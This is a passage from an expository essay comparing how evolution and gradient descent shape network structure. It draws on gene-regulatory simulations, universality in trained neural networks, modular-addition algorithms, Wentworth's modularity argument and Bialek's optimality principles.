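it lies a fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of the way from the head, whatever the embryo's length. With *w* = 1/3, for instance, it is always a quarter of the way along.

One task was to divide the embryo into four equal domains, each with a single active gene. Friedman and colleagues did 2,000 runs across five combinations of morphogen gradients, 1,000 with an explicit reward for scaling and 1,000 without. The runs produced 107 networks with four domains that scaled fully, 88 of them in runs with the reward.

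The 107 networks from successful runs produced almost the same pattern by different mechanisms. Friedman and colleagues deleted genes and groups of links from each network and simulated it again. In some networks the boundaries hardly moved, because the morphogens set them directly. In others, scaling broke down without repression between neighboring genes. The rest fell between these extremes.

The other task was to maximize positional information, which is how much the activity of all four genes together reveals about a cell's position. Any combination of active genes was acceptable. This version had three morphogens, as in the fruit fly, with random variation in their levels. It also limited total gene activity and fixed the signs of some links in advance.

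The networks reached about 4.4 bits on average, enough to distinguish roughly 21 positions, compared with 4.2 bits measured in real fly embryos. The patterns varied widely from run to run, and about as widely when the networks had to be equally precise along the whole embryo. Stronger variation in the morphogens made the patterns somewhat more alike and led to more feedback among the genes.

Adding the scaling requirement had a much larger effect. Of 400 runs, 67 produced networks that scaled fully, and 50 of those shared one basic pattern, which resembles the one in flies. Those 50 networks fell into a few tight groups. In the largest group, neighboring genes repressed each other weakly and genes farther apart repressed each other strongly, an arrangement biologists had already proposed for the fly.

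| What the network had to do | Patterns of gene activity | Regulatory architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Form four equal domains that scale | Nearly the same | A continuum, from control by morphogens to control by other genes |
| Maximize positional information | Many | Moderately varied |
| Maximize positional information and scale | Mostly one basic pattern | A few groups |

Scaling alone can't explain the narrowing, because the domain networks also scaled and still used many architectures. It seems to come from combining scaling with high positional information. The fixed signs probably made all the positional-information networks more alike, but the signs were fixed both with and without scaling, so they don't explain the difference between the last two rows.

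It is less clear why so few architectures remained. Few may meet both requirements, in which case the structure is close to a task requirement within this model. Or many may meet them but gradient descent easily reaches only a few, which would be search bias. Friedman and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Doing so would require comparing optimized networks with a sample of all networks that perform equally well, as Kaneko and Kikuchi did. Other search methods are too slow to produce thousands of networks and have biases of their own.

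Many architectures can compensate approximately for a 5% change in length, so Friedman and colleagues also predict that fewer could compensate for larger changes. This prediction could be tested in the same model.

### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that separately trained neural networks learn the same features and circuits, a claim they called universality. Their best-known example is the curve detector, a unit in an image classifier that responds to curves in a particular orientation. They found curve detectors, computed by similar circuits, in the early layers of many classifiers.

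Language models have a well-known example too, the induction head, which is a kind of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. Suppose "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later. One attention head has already recorded, at each word, which word came before it. At the second "Mrs," an induction head uses this record to find "Dalloway," the word that followed the first "Mrs," and makes the model more likely to predict it.

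These examples show that some circuits recur, but not how much of a network they make up. Researchers are also more likely to notice and publish a circuit they recognize from another model.

The methods for finding circuits can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, toward finding differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used an automated search to find circuits in Pythia language models under five input conditions. Nearly 90% of the connections that appeared in only one condition turned up in just one of three repeated searches. Of the connections common to all five conditions, 60% to 82% turned up in all three searches, depending on the model. These shared connections alone gave the correct word 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit gave it. Much of the apparent variety therefore came from the search and the choice of inputs, while the main mechanism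 stayed the same.

### One family of algorithms, many choices

Convergence between mechanisms is easier to check on a task for which researchers can work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine operations from a mathematical group. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120.

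Addition on a clock face is a simpler case. Earlier work had shown how a network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, on a clock with 113 hours. It treats them as angles and scores each possible answer *c* by

cos[2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113].

For any whole number *k* from 1 to 56, the score is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With only one *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so networks use several and add the scores. There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five values of *k*.

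Chughtai and colleagues found that the same approach works for other groups, with matrices in place of angles. The network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with each possible answer. The group of rearrangements of five objects has six useful kinds of matrix. The simplest is a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This number rules out only half the answers, so the network has to combine it with a larger matrix.

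One network was checked in detail. It used the simplest kind of matrix and a kind of four-by-four matrix. Removing the part of the hidden layer that held the product of the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The matrices could already be read from the network, and this result is evidence about mechanism because it shows that the network's answers depended on them.

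Chughtai and colleagues found that every network they examined, across seven groups and two network designs, used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on the rearrangements, changing only the random seed, the networks did not all learn the same kinds of matrix. Most used two kinds, while some used more. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a principle but apply it in somewhat arbitrary ways. Under strong universality, all the networks would have learned the same features and circuits.

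Two of the six kinds consist of four-by-four matrices. Both work, but the networks learned one more often, even though the other performs better for a given total size of the weights. The most likely explanation is search bias.

### Clocks and pizzas

In the same year, another team reported that networks can learn two different algorithms for clock addition. The "clock" algorithm, described above, adds the angles of the two numbers, while the "pizza" algorithm averages their positions on the circle.

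On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and so does the average of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their average lies toward 8, on the opposite side. So a point in the direction of either 2 or 8 indicates a sum of 4. The method fails for 5 and 11 because they are opposite each other, which puts their average at the center. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers arranged in different orders.

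*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms, though they appear to produce the same behavior through different mechanisms, are the same at a more abstract level. Both resemble the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each group of neurons likewise narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. In one pizza network that adds on a 59-hour clock, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it.

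Whether the networks converge therefore depends on how abstractly we describe them. If the description is abstract enough, they all converge, since every network that learned the task "adds the numbers." A shared description is informative only if a network could have solved the task without fitting that description. The remainder description is informative because a network could instead have memorized a table of sums. But someone who wanted to edit a network's weights would still need to know whether it used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

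### How much do language models share?

Nobody knows the complete algorithm that a language model runs, so researchers count the parts that match between models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons tended to have clear meanings.

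Models can have a lot in common even when few of their neurons match. For example, one network may store *x* and *y* in separate neurons while another stores *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, which is the same information with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and vary equally, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from different seeds normally learn the same features up to a rotation. If so, tools that work on a network's activity should carry over to another network once researchers correct for the rotation, while tools that work on individual weights should carry over less well. Results from a two-layer transformer and a small Pythia model fit this. However, a rotation in a space with many dimensions is flexible enough to make even unrelated data look somewhat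 similar, so such claims need a null model that shows how good a match the same procedure finds by chance.

Another approach is to look for features instead of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained such autoencoders for Gemini more than once, with different seeds. The share of features with a match in the other run was 92% for a list of 512 features, 87% for 4,096, and 54% for 32,768.

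That disagreement comes from the measuring tool, since only the autoencoders' seeds varied. If two large autoencoders agree on only about half their features for the same model, we can't attribute a similar mismatch between two models to the models themselves.

At a coarser scale, separately trained models can look very similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how small language models respond to different kinds of text and found a similar overall shape in four models with different seeds, including a distinct "fin" for spaces. Finer details differed, and the researchers studied only one of the four closely.

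Differences between runs matter if people use a trained model to learn about its subject. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on medical data. A circuit found in one such model is not a reliable account of a disease unless it also appears when researchers retrain the model from other seeds.

### Do all good models see the same world?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the broader claim that models should converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test it, the researchers checked whether the same items are similar in different models. For instance, if a picture of a fox is closest to a picture of a wolf in an image model, they checked whether the captions are also close in a language model. Agreement was higher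 among more capable models.

Critics replied that many similarity measures tend to give larger networks higher scores, whether or not the networks have learned the same things. When they compared the scores with those of shuffled data, much of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items were still close neighbors in different models. They therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on these local relationships. As with motifs, how much of the pattern needed explaining depended on the choice of null model.

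Similarity measures can also miss real agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that two networks that store the same features can score low on one common measure if each network stores more features than it has units.

If models agreed completely about which items are similar, their representations would have converged, but we would still not know how the models arrived at those representations or what they do with them.

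### Do stricter demands leave fewer mechanisms?

A new requirement narrows the set of possible circuits only if some circuits that met the earlier requirements fail it. In Payne and Wagner's model circuits, each added function ruled out more wirings. In Friedman's networks, requiring scaling eliminated most of the patterns, but requiring equal precision did not.

Recurrent neural networks are useful for testing this more widely because their units feed back into one another, which lets them hold information over time, as gene networks with feedback do. In 2024, Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many tasks at once. The networks reused what the researchers called dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity rather than wiring, such as a stable state that stores a memory. The finding is mainly about one network reusing a solution for several tasks, so it doesn't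 show that every network would find that solution.

Separately trained networks often differ. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks with identical settings on three tasks that involved timing or comparing signals, and found qualitatively different solutions that fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, though one group of units stayed largely independent of the others in most runs.

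When recurrent networks do converge on the same solution, search bias may be the reason. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a direct test. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, then trained new ones with a penalty if their activity could be predicted from that of the earlier networks. The new networks still learned the tasks, but with clearly different dynamics, and some did better in difficult conditions. Ordinary training therefore tended to find the usual solution even though the tasks allowed others.

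Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of how task difficulty affects convergence, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks and compared the networks' behavior, activity over time, and weights. On more complex tasks, the networks had more similar activity but less similar weights. Harder tasks thus seem to favor a common way of processing information but not a common wiring. Similarly, in the plant simulations, the selected pattern held steady while the links producing it changed.

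Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions, a hard task forces even individual units to match across networks. A network that only adds and multiplies by fixed weights can hold *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* in place of *x* and *y* with no effect on its outputs. This changes if each unit passes on its total only when the total is positive. Units for *x* and *y* then switch on where *x* or *y* crosses zero, while units for *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* switch on at the diagonals *y* = −*x* and *y* = *x*. A later layer can't turn one set of outputs into the other by adding them up with different weights.

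Their theorem starts with two networks whose activity matches in two neighboring layers, apart from a linear transformation such as a rotation. Let *d* be the number of units in the earlier layer, and let *m* be the smallest number whose switching the task makes necessary in that layer. The share of units that match one to one is then at least

*m*/*d*.

In a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that if the task needs 80 of them, at least 80% have a counterpart in the other network, but the guarantee falls to 10% for an easy task that needs only ten.

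A further theorem explains why the layers might match. If two networks match at the final layer and have no redundant units, the match generally extends to the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

Large trained networks are rarely minimal, so the theorems may have little bearing on them. Yet Huang and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks were more alike than smaller ones in behavior, activity and weights. Since the larger networks had spare capacity, something other than a shortage of solutions must be making them similar.

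The theorems also make an exception for the transformer's residual stream, the shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Yamins and Nayebi found that individual directions in this stream need not match between networks, even when the units and attention heads that read from it do match. A search for matching directions there could miss a mechanism that the two networks share.

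## Which differences between evolution and gradient descent matter for the comparison?

John Wentworth has argued that the order biologists found in cells should also appear in trained neural networks. The argument works only if evolution and gradient descent share whatever produced that order.

### From cells to trained networks in four steps

In *Book Review* and a companion post, *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), with a later comment on it, Wentworth argues roughly as follows:

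1. Evolution does not aim for circuits that people can understand, yet biologists have found many of them.
2. The modules in organisms match separate parts of what the environment demands.
3. Training is also optimization in a structured environment.
4. Trained networks are therefore likely to have modular insides that people can understand.

Much of his evidence for step 1 comes from circuits that keep working when their parts vary. For example, a cell with 20% more receptors than usual could easily overestimate a signal by 20%. One design avoids this by having the same receptors both add a chemical tag to a messenger molecule and remove it. If *R* is the number of receptors and *x* is the share of messengers with a tag,

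d*x*/d*t* = *R*[*a*(1 − *x*) − *bx*],

where the signal sets *a* and *b*. The share settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever *R* is. Removing the tags looks wasteful until we know what problem it solves.

For step 2, Wentworth points out that an animal may have to eat new food without having to breathe differently, and that animals have separate systems for digestion and breathing. A ribosome's task hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious job of their own. These are examples rather than measurements, and Wentworth wrote that he had not seen quantitative evidence on how realistic the theory of modularly varying goals is. The correlation between bacteria's habitats and their modularity largely disappeared when the database improved.

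The argument is weakest in moving from step 3 to step 4. Wentworth himself notes that genetic algorithms also optimize but usually produce a mess. He thinks organisms became modular because their goals kept changing piece by piece. By that reasoning, a network trained on one fixed goal might turn out more like a ribosome. He also cited findings of modularity in trained networks, but such findings have since turned out to depend on how modularity is measured.

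### The circuits that reach a textbook

Readers of the review objected that a textbook contains only the circuits people have understood. If biologists had worked out 40 of 100 circuits, the book would contain the same 40 whether the other 60 were simple or too tangled to understand.

Wentworth replied that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, so failing to understand a system never proves that it is opaque, although understanding it does show that it is intelligible. He accepted that opaque systems exist, and gave cryptography as an example. He added that he had called many systems in several fields intractable and had usually been wrong.

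These are good reasons not to give up on biology, but they don't make the textbook a fair sample. If only successes count as evidence, evidence of intelligibility will accumulate even if most circuits are opaque. Wentworth's own record has a similar bias, because he could discover that he was wrong about a system only if someone later understood it. It would be fairer to choose circuits at random and record how many of them biologists can explain with a fixed amount of effort.

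Another reader thought the conclusion was almost trivial, since a clever person can understand nearly any mechanism eventually. Wentworth disagreed, because the shortest full description of an organism might fill thousands of pages and, with no pattern left to shorten it, would look like random noise to a human reader. The same could be true of a network with billions of weights.

### Random wiring that predicts well

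It is tempting to assume that a circuit that works well must have well-organized wiring. The first article in Frank's series *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025) gives a counterexample, a reservoir network. Its internal links are random and never change. At each step, every node takes a new value,

new *x* = (1 − α)*x* + α tanh(Σ *wx* + *vu*),

where *u* is the current input, *w* and *v* are fixed random strengths, and the sum runs over the nodes that feed into this one. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and α sets how fast the node changes.

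Frank's network had 20 nodes, with about 60% of the possible links missing. Its input was the sum of three sine waves. Frank fitted only a readout, a weighted sum of the nodes' values, to predict the input two time units ahead. After fitting on 200 time units, the readout also predicted the next 100 well. It used only 7 of the 20 nodes, because Frank had put a small penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, it used all 20 and its predictions were nearly perfect.

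A smaller example shows how this can work. Suppose node A keeps half of its previous value and adds the new input, while node B keeps a quarter. Both start at zero and receive *u*<sub>1</sub> and then *u*<sub>2</sub>, so

*A* = *u*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>/2 and *B* = *u*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>/4.

If the input is changing steadily, its next value is 2*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>, which equals 8*B* − 6*A*. For inputs of 1 and 2, *A* is 2.5 and *B* is 2.25, so the prediction is 3. Almost any two different rates of forgetting would work if the coefficients in the readout were changed to match. Someone who examined only the nodes would find nothing specific to prediction.

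Ordinary training also changes the internal weights, so trained networks need not be as random as a reservoir. Frank notes that adding some structure to a reservoir often improves its performance or makes a smaller one sufficient. But when random wiring is good enough, good performance is not evidence that optimization has organized the network's internal structure.

### The same network trained both ways

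In *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025) compared evolution and gradient descent directly. They simulated a network of 15 kinds of molecule that bind to each other in pairs. Six kinds were inputs, and the network had to recognize which of three noisy mixtures of these inputs was present. The strengths of 90 possible bonds served as the network's weights. In the evolutionary version, mutation multiplied each strength by a random factor, and the best variant became the parent of the next generation.

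Gradient descent worked only slightly better than evolution. Tkachenko and colleagues then ran each method 20 times on one set of mixtures, and no two runs gave the same wiring. Five strong bonds appeared in most of the networks trained by gradient descent, while only two were constant across the evolved networks.

In this simulation, gradient descent was somewhat more repeatable than evolution, but most of the wiring was arbitrary under either method. It did not include gene duplication, recombination or changing goals, so we can't use it to judge whether those differences matter.

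### Copied genes and fixed architectures

Findings about motifs and modules that spread through gene duplication are among the least likely to carry over to neural networks, because gradient descent doesn't copy parts of a network. The nearest equivalent is when engineers design a network to reuse a part, such as by applying the same filter across an image.

A cell also lacks a link until a mutation creates it, whereas a neural network usually starts with every link in place and a random weight on each. In *Optimality as a Generative Principle for Network Structure*, Mikaberidze, Mikaberidze and Taylor (2026) instead started every weight at zero when they trained four-node networks to act as logic gates. The networks had only two steps to produce an answer, so a link could affect the answer only if it lay on a two-step path from an input to the output. Training strengthened those links and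 left the rest at zero, which made the networks sparse without any penalty. If the weights had started at random values, training would not have shrunk the irrelevant ones.

Architecture doesn't explain every difference between evolved and trained networks. In the skull experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layers and types of unit as a layered version of the evolved one. Some of the units had a bell-shaped response, which makes it easy to draw a symmetric picture, but the trained network still built the two sides of the skull separately.

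### One mutation or every weight at once

Large populations become robust to mutation because fragile networks lose more of their offspring. A single training run has no offspring, so this explanation doesn't apply to gradient descent. But the random choice of examples in each batch may have a similar effect. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, notes that a partly random search tends to favor optima where many combinations of parameters work about equally well. That would be some reason to expect trained networks to be robust too.

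A mutation usually changes one link or a few, while gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights in a coordinated way. Tangled wiring therefore probably hinders gradient descent less, which weakens the argument that networks need modules to improve.

But tidy wiring can help a network that has to keep learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks with nearly the same output but different internal structures. One task was to compute the absolute value of *x*, whose graph is a symmetric V. In a network they built by hand, a single weight could change the slope on both sides of the V. They repeatedly trained each network on positive inputs only, first toward a new slope and then back to the old one.

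The hand-built networks preserved the negative side much better than ordinary trained networks did. In a tangled network, many weights affect both sides, so training can restore the positive side with a different combination of weights that leaves the negative side wrong. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage for Picbreeder's evolved networks over trained ones. Even a tidy network could break if the new slope was too far from the old one. Training toward a single goal never tests whether a network can relearn one side without losing the other, so it doesn't favor tidy wiring.

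### Costly molecules and cheap arithmetic

Proteins take time to build up, but an artificial unit in a feedforward network takes its new value in one step, so it gains nothing from the faster response of self-repression or the delay of a feed-forward loop. Networks that process signals over time might benefit from these. Training also doesn't penalize links in a neural network by default.

Several common training methods do resemble biological costs or noise, but they favor different structures. Suppose that a weight *w* changes the loss by

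−0.1*w* + ½*w*².

Without a penalty, the best value of the weight is 0.1. A penalty of 0.2 times the size of the weight reduces it to exactly zero, because any nonzero weight would add more penalty than benefit. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step, acts like a penalty on the square of the weight. A penalty of 0.1*w*² reduces this weight only to about 0.083, so the link remains.

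Weight decay can also favor redundant links. If two links can do the same job, giving each a weight of 0.5 makes the sum of squared weights 0.5, compared with 1 for a single link with a weight of 1. Dropout has a similar effect. If it zeroes each input half the time and doubles it otherwise, an input of 1 through the single link becomes either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Splitting the weight between two links reduces the variance to 0.5. Neither method is a good substitute for a fixed penalty on every link, because that penalty would favor a single link.

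Mutation itself can act as a penalty. In Tkachenko and colleagues' simulations, mutations could weaken bonds more often than they strengthened them. Without selection, a 16% bias would lower the logarithm of a bond's strength over 400 generations by 64 times the typical size of one mutation, while random fluctuations would change it by only about 20 times that size. The bias made the networks sparser but less tolerant of noise, so penalties and noise can favor opposite kinds of wiring.

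Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main reason cells are modular, partly because the costs would have to balance the benefits of connections, which seems too delicate a condition to explain modules throughout biology. If he is right, it matters less to the comparison that neural networks have no connection costs. Engineers could also reward orderly structure more directly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a loss term that encourages regular patterns of activity like those in Picbreeder's networks.

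### Changing goals and mixed data

Engineers usually train a model on a mixture of examples rather than on one task after another. This can have the same benefit as changing goals. In an earlier example, a circuit with the output *ax* + *by* faced two alternating goals, one requiring *a* + *b* = 1 and the other *a* − *b* = 1. If every batch contains examples of both, the loss is

(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (*a* − *b* − 1)².

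It is lowest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the solution without the unnecessary link. The pressure to keep this solution is constant, unlike with alternating goals. This supports Wentworth's argument as it applies to models trained on varied data.

In a larger network, many non-modular solutions may satisfy all the examples, and mixed data alone doesn't favor a modular one. Alternating goals might favor modular solutions by rewarding networks that adapt quickly, although one attempt to replicate that result failed.

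Kumar and colleagues also suspect that the goal matters more than the optimizer. They expect evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed goal to produce tangled representations too, and they think gradient descent might produce fewer of them if it searched for novelty. Picbreeder differed from their network training in both goal and search method, so the skull experiment can't separate their effects.

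### Populations and single runs

Natural selection can't reliably favor a very small benefit in a small population. A variant that leaves 0.1% more offspring spreads or disappears mostly by luck among 100 individuals, but selection strongly affects its chances among a million. Frank therefore expects bacteria, which have large populations and little room for extra protein, to have less random wiring than animals and plants. If so, *E. coli*, which provided much of the evidence for motifs, may have unusually tidy wiring even for a living thing.

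Training can exploit a tiny benefit that shows up consistently across batches, but it won't necessarily remove useless links, as mutation tends to do in bacteria. The closest equivalent in training is weight decay. Without it, a weight with no effect on the loss would keep its value. With decay of 0.1% per step, that weight would shrink to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

Recombination puts genes into new combinations, which might favor genes that work well with many partners. Dropout creates a similar pressure by changing which units are active together. How much this pressure affects wiring is unclear. In Chapel and de Boer's simulations, mixing the parents' genes had little effect on the eventual complexity of gene regulation.

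### Few regulators and many parameters

Neural networks usually have far more weights than a cell has regulators. Frank (2025) notes in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection* that machine-learning circuits tend to be unrealistically large for cells.

Extra parameters often mean more ways to do the same job. Bialek describes a simulated recurrent network of 100 neurons, with 10,000 links between them, that had to filter a signal in a particular way. Only about 100 of the 10,000 independent ways to change the links significantly affected performance. Large networks with very different weights may therefore perform the same function, so biological findings about particular wiring patterns are a poor guide to such networks.

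### When optimality predicts a mechanism

If one design is much better than the rest, we can sometimes predict it without looking inside the organism. Bialek's classic example is the insect eye, which consists of many small lenses. A lens of width *d* on a head of radius *R* covers an angle of about *d*/*R*, so narrower lenses give a finer image. But a narrow lens also blurs light of wavelength *λ* over an angle of about *λ*/*d*. The best compromise is where the two are equal:

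*d* = √(*λR*).

For a wavelength of 0.5 micrometers and a radius of 1 millimeter, this gives lenses about 22 micrometers wide. An insect with a head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. The biologist Horace Barlow measured insects in a museum collection and found that lens size did grow with the square root of head size.

The same reasoning can predict a calculation. The speed of a pattern moving across the eye is minus the rate at which brightness changes over time, divided by the rate at which it changes across space. When the image is faint or noisy, dividing by a small number magnifies errors, so multiplying the two rates gives a better estimate. That estimate is flawed, since doubling the contrast quadruples the apparent speed, but it matches a rule that biologists inferred from insect behavior in the 1950s. Multiplying was also the best approach for most of what a camera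 imitating a fly's eye recorded on a walk in the woods. This is good support for the idea that a circuit can reflect the statistics of its environment, though the reasoning predicts the calculation rather than the wiring.

Optimality predicts little about structure when ordinary designs are nearly as good as the best one. The receptors in human retinas are irregularly placed, while those in insect eyes form a regular grid. In a calculation with 1,141 receptors, Bialek and colleagues found that, over a wide range of conditions, a completely random arrangement captured only a few percent less information than a regular one.

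Performance can also depend strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others, much as a minimum of the loss can be sharp in some directions and flat in others. If one combination has 10,000 times the curvature of another, the second can vary 100 times as far for the same increase in loss. Bialek and colleagues found many combinations that barely affect performance, both in models of biological circuits and in neural networks that classify images. So we may not be able to predict a network's individual weights even if it is nearly optimal.

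Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to predict a gene circuit this way in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle* (2023). They modeled the four genes that help pattern a fruit fly embryo, using more than 50 adjustable parameters. They based the limits on resources on measurements, including a limit of about 500 RNA copies of each gene per nucleus. They then used a program to search for the parameters that made the genes' activity reveal as much as possible about each nucleus's position.

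The best network closely resembled the fly's in its interactions and patterns of activity. It conveyed about 4.2 bits of information about position, compared with 4.3 ± 0.1 in real embryos, even though the model was not fitted to the fly's data in the usual way. However, the program first searched near the fly's real pattern, then removed that guidance to check that it had found a true optimum. The result therefore shows only that the fly's pattern is close to one optimum. Friedman and colleagues started a similar model from random parameters and found many others that conveyed about as much information.
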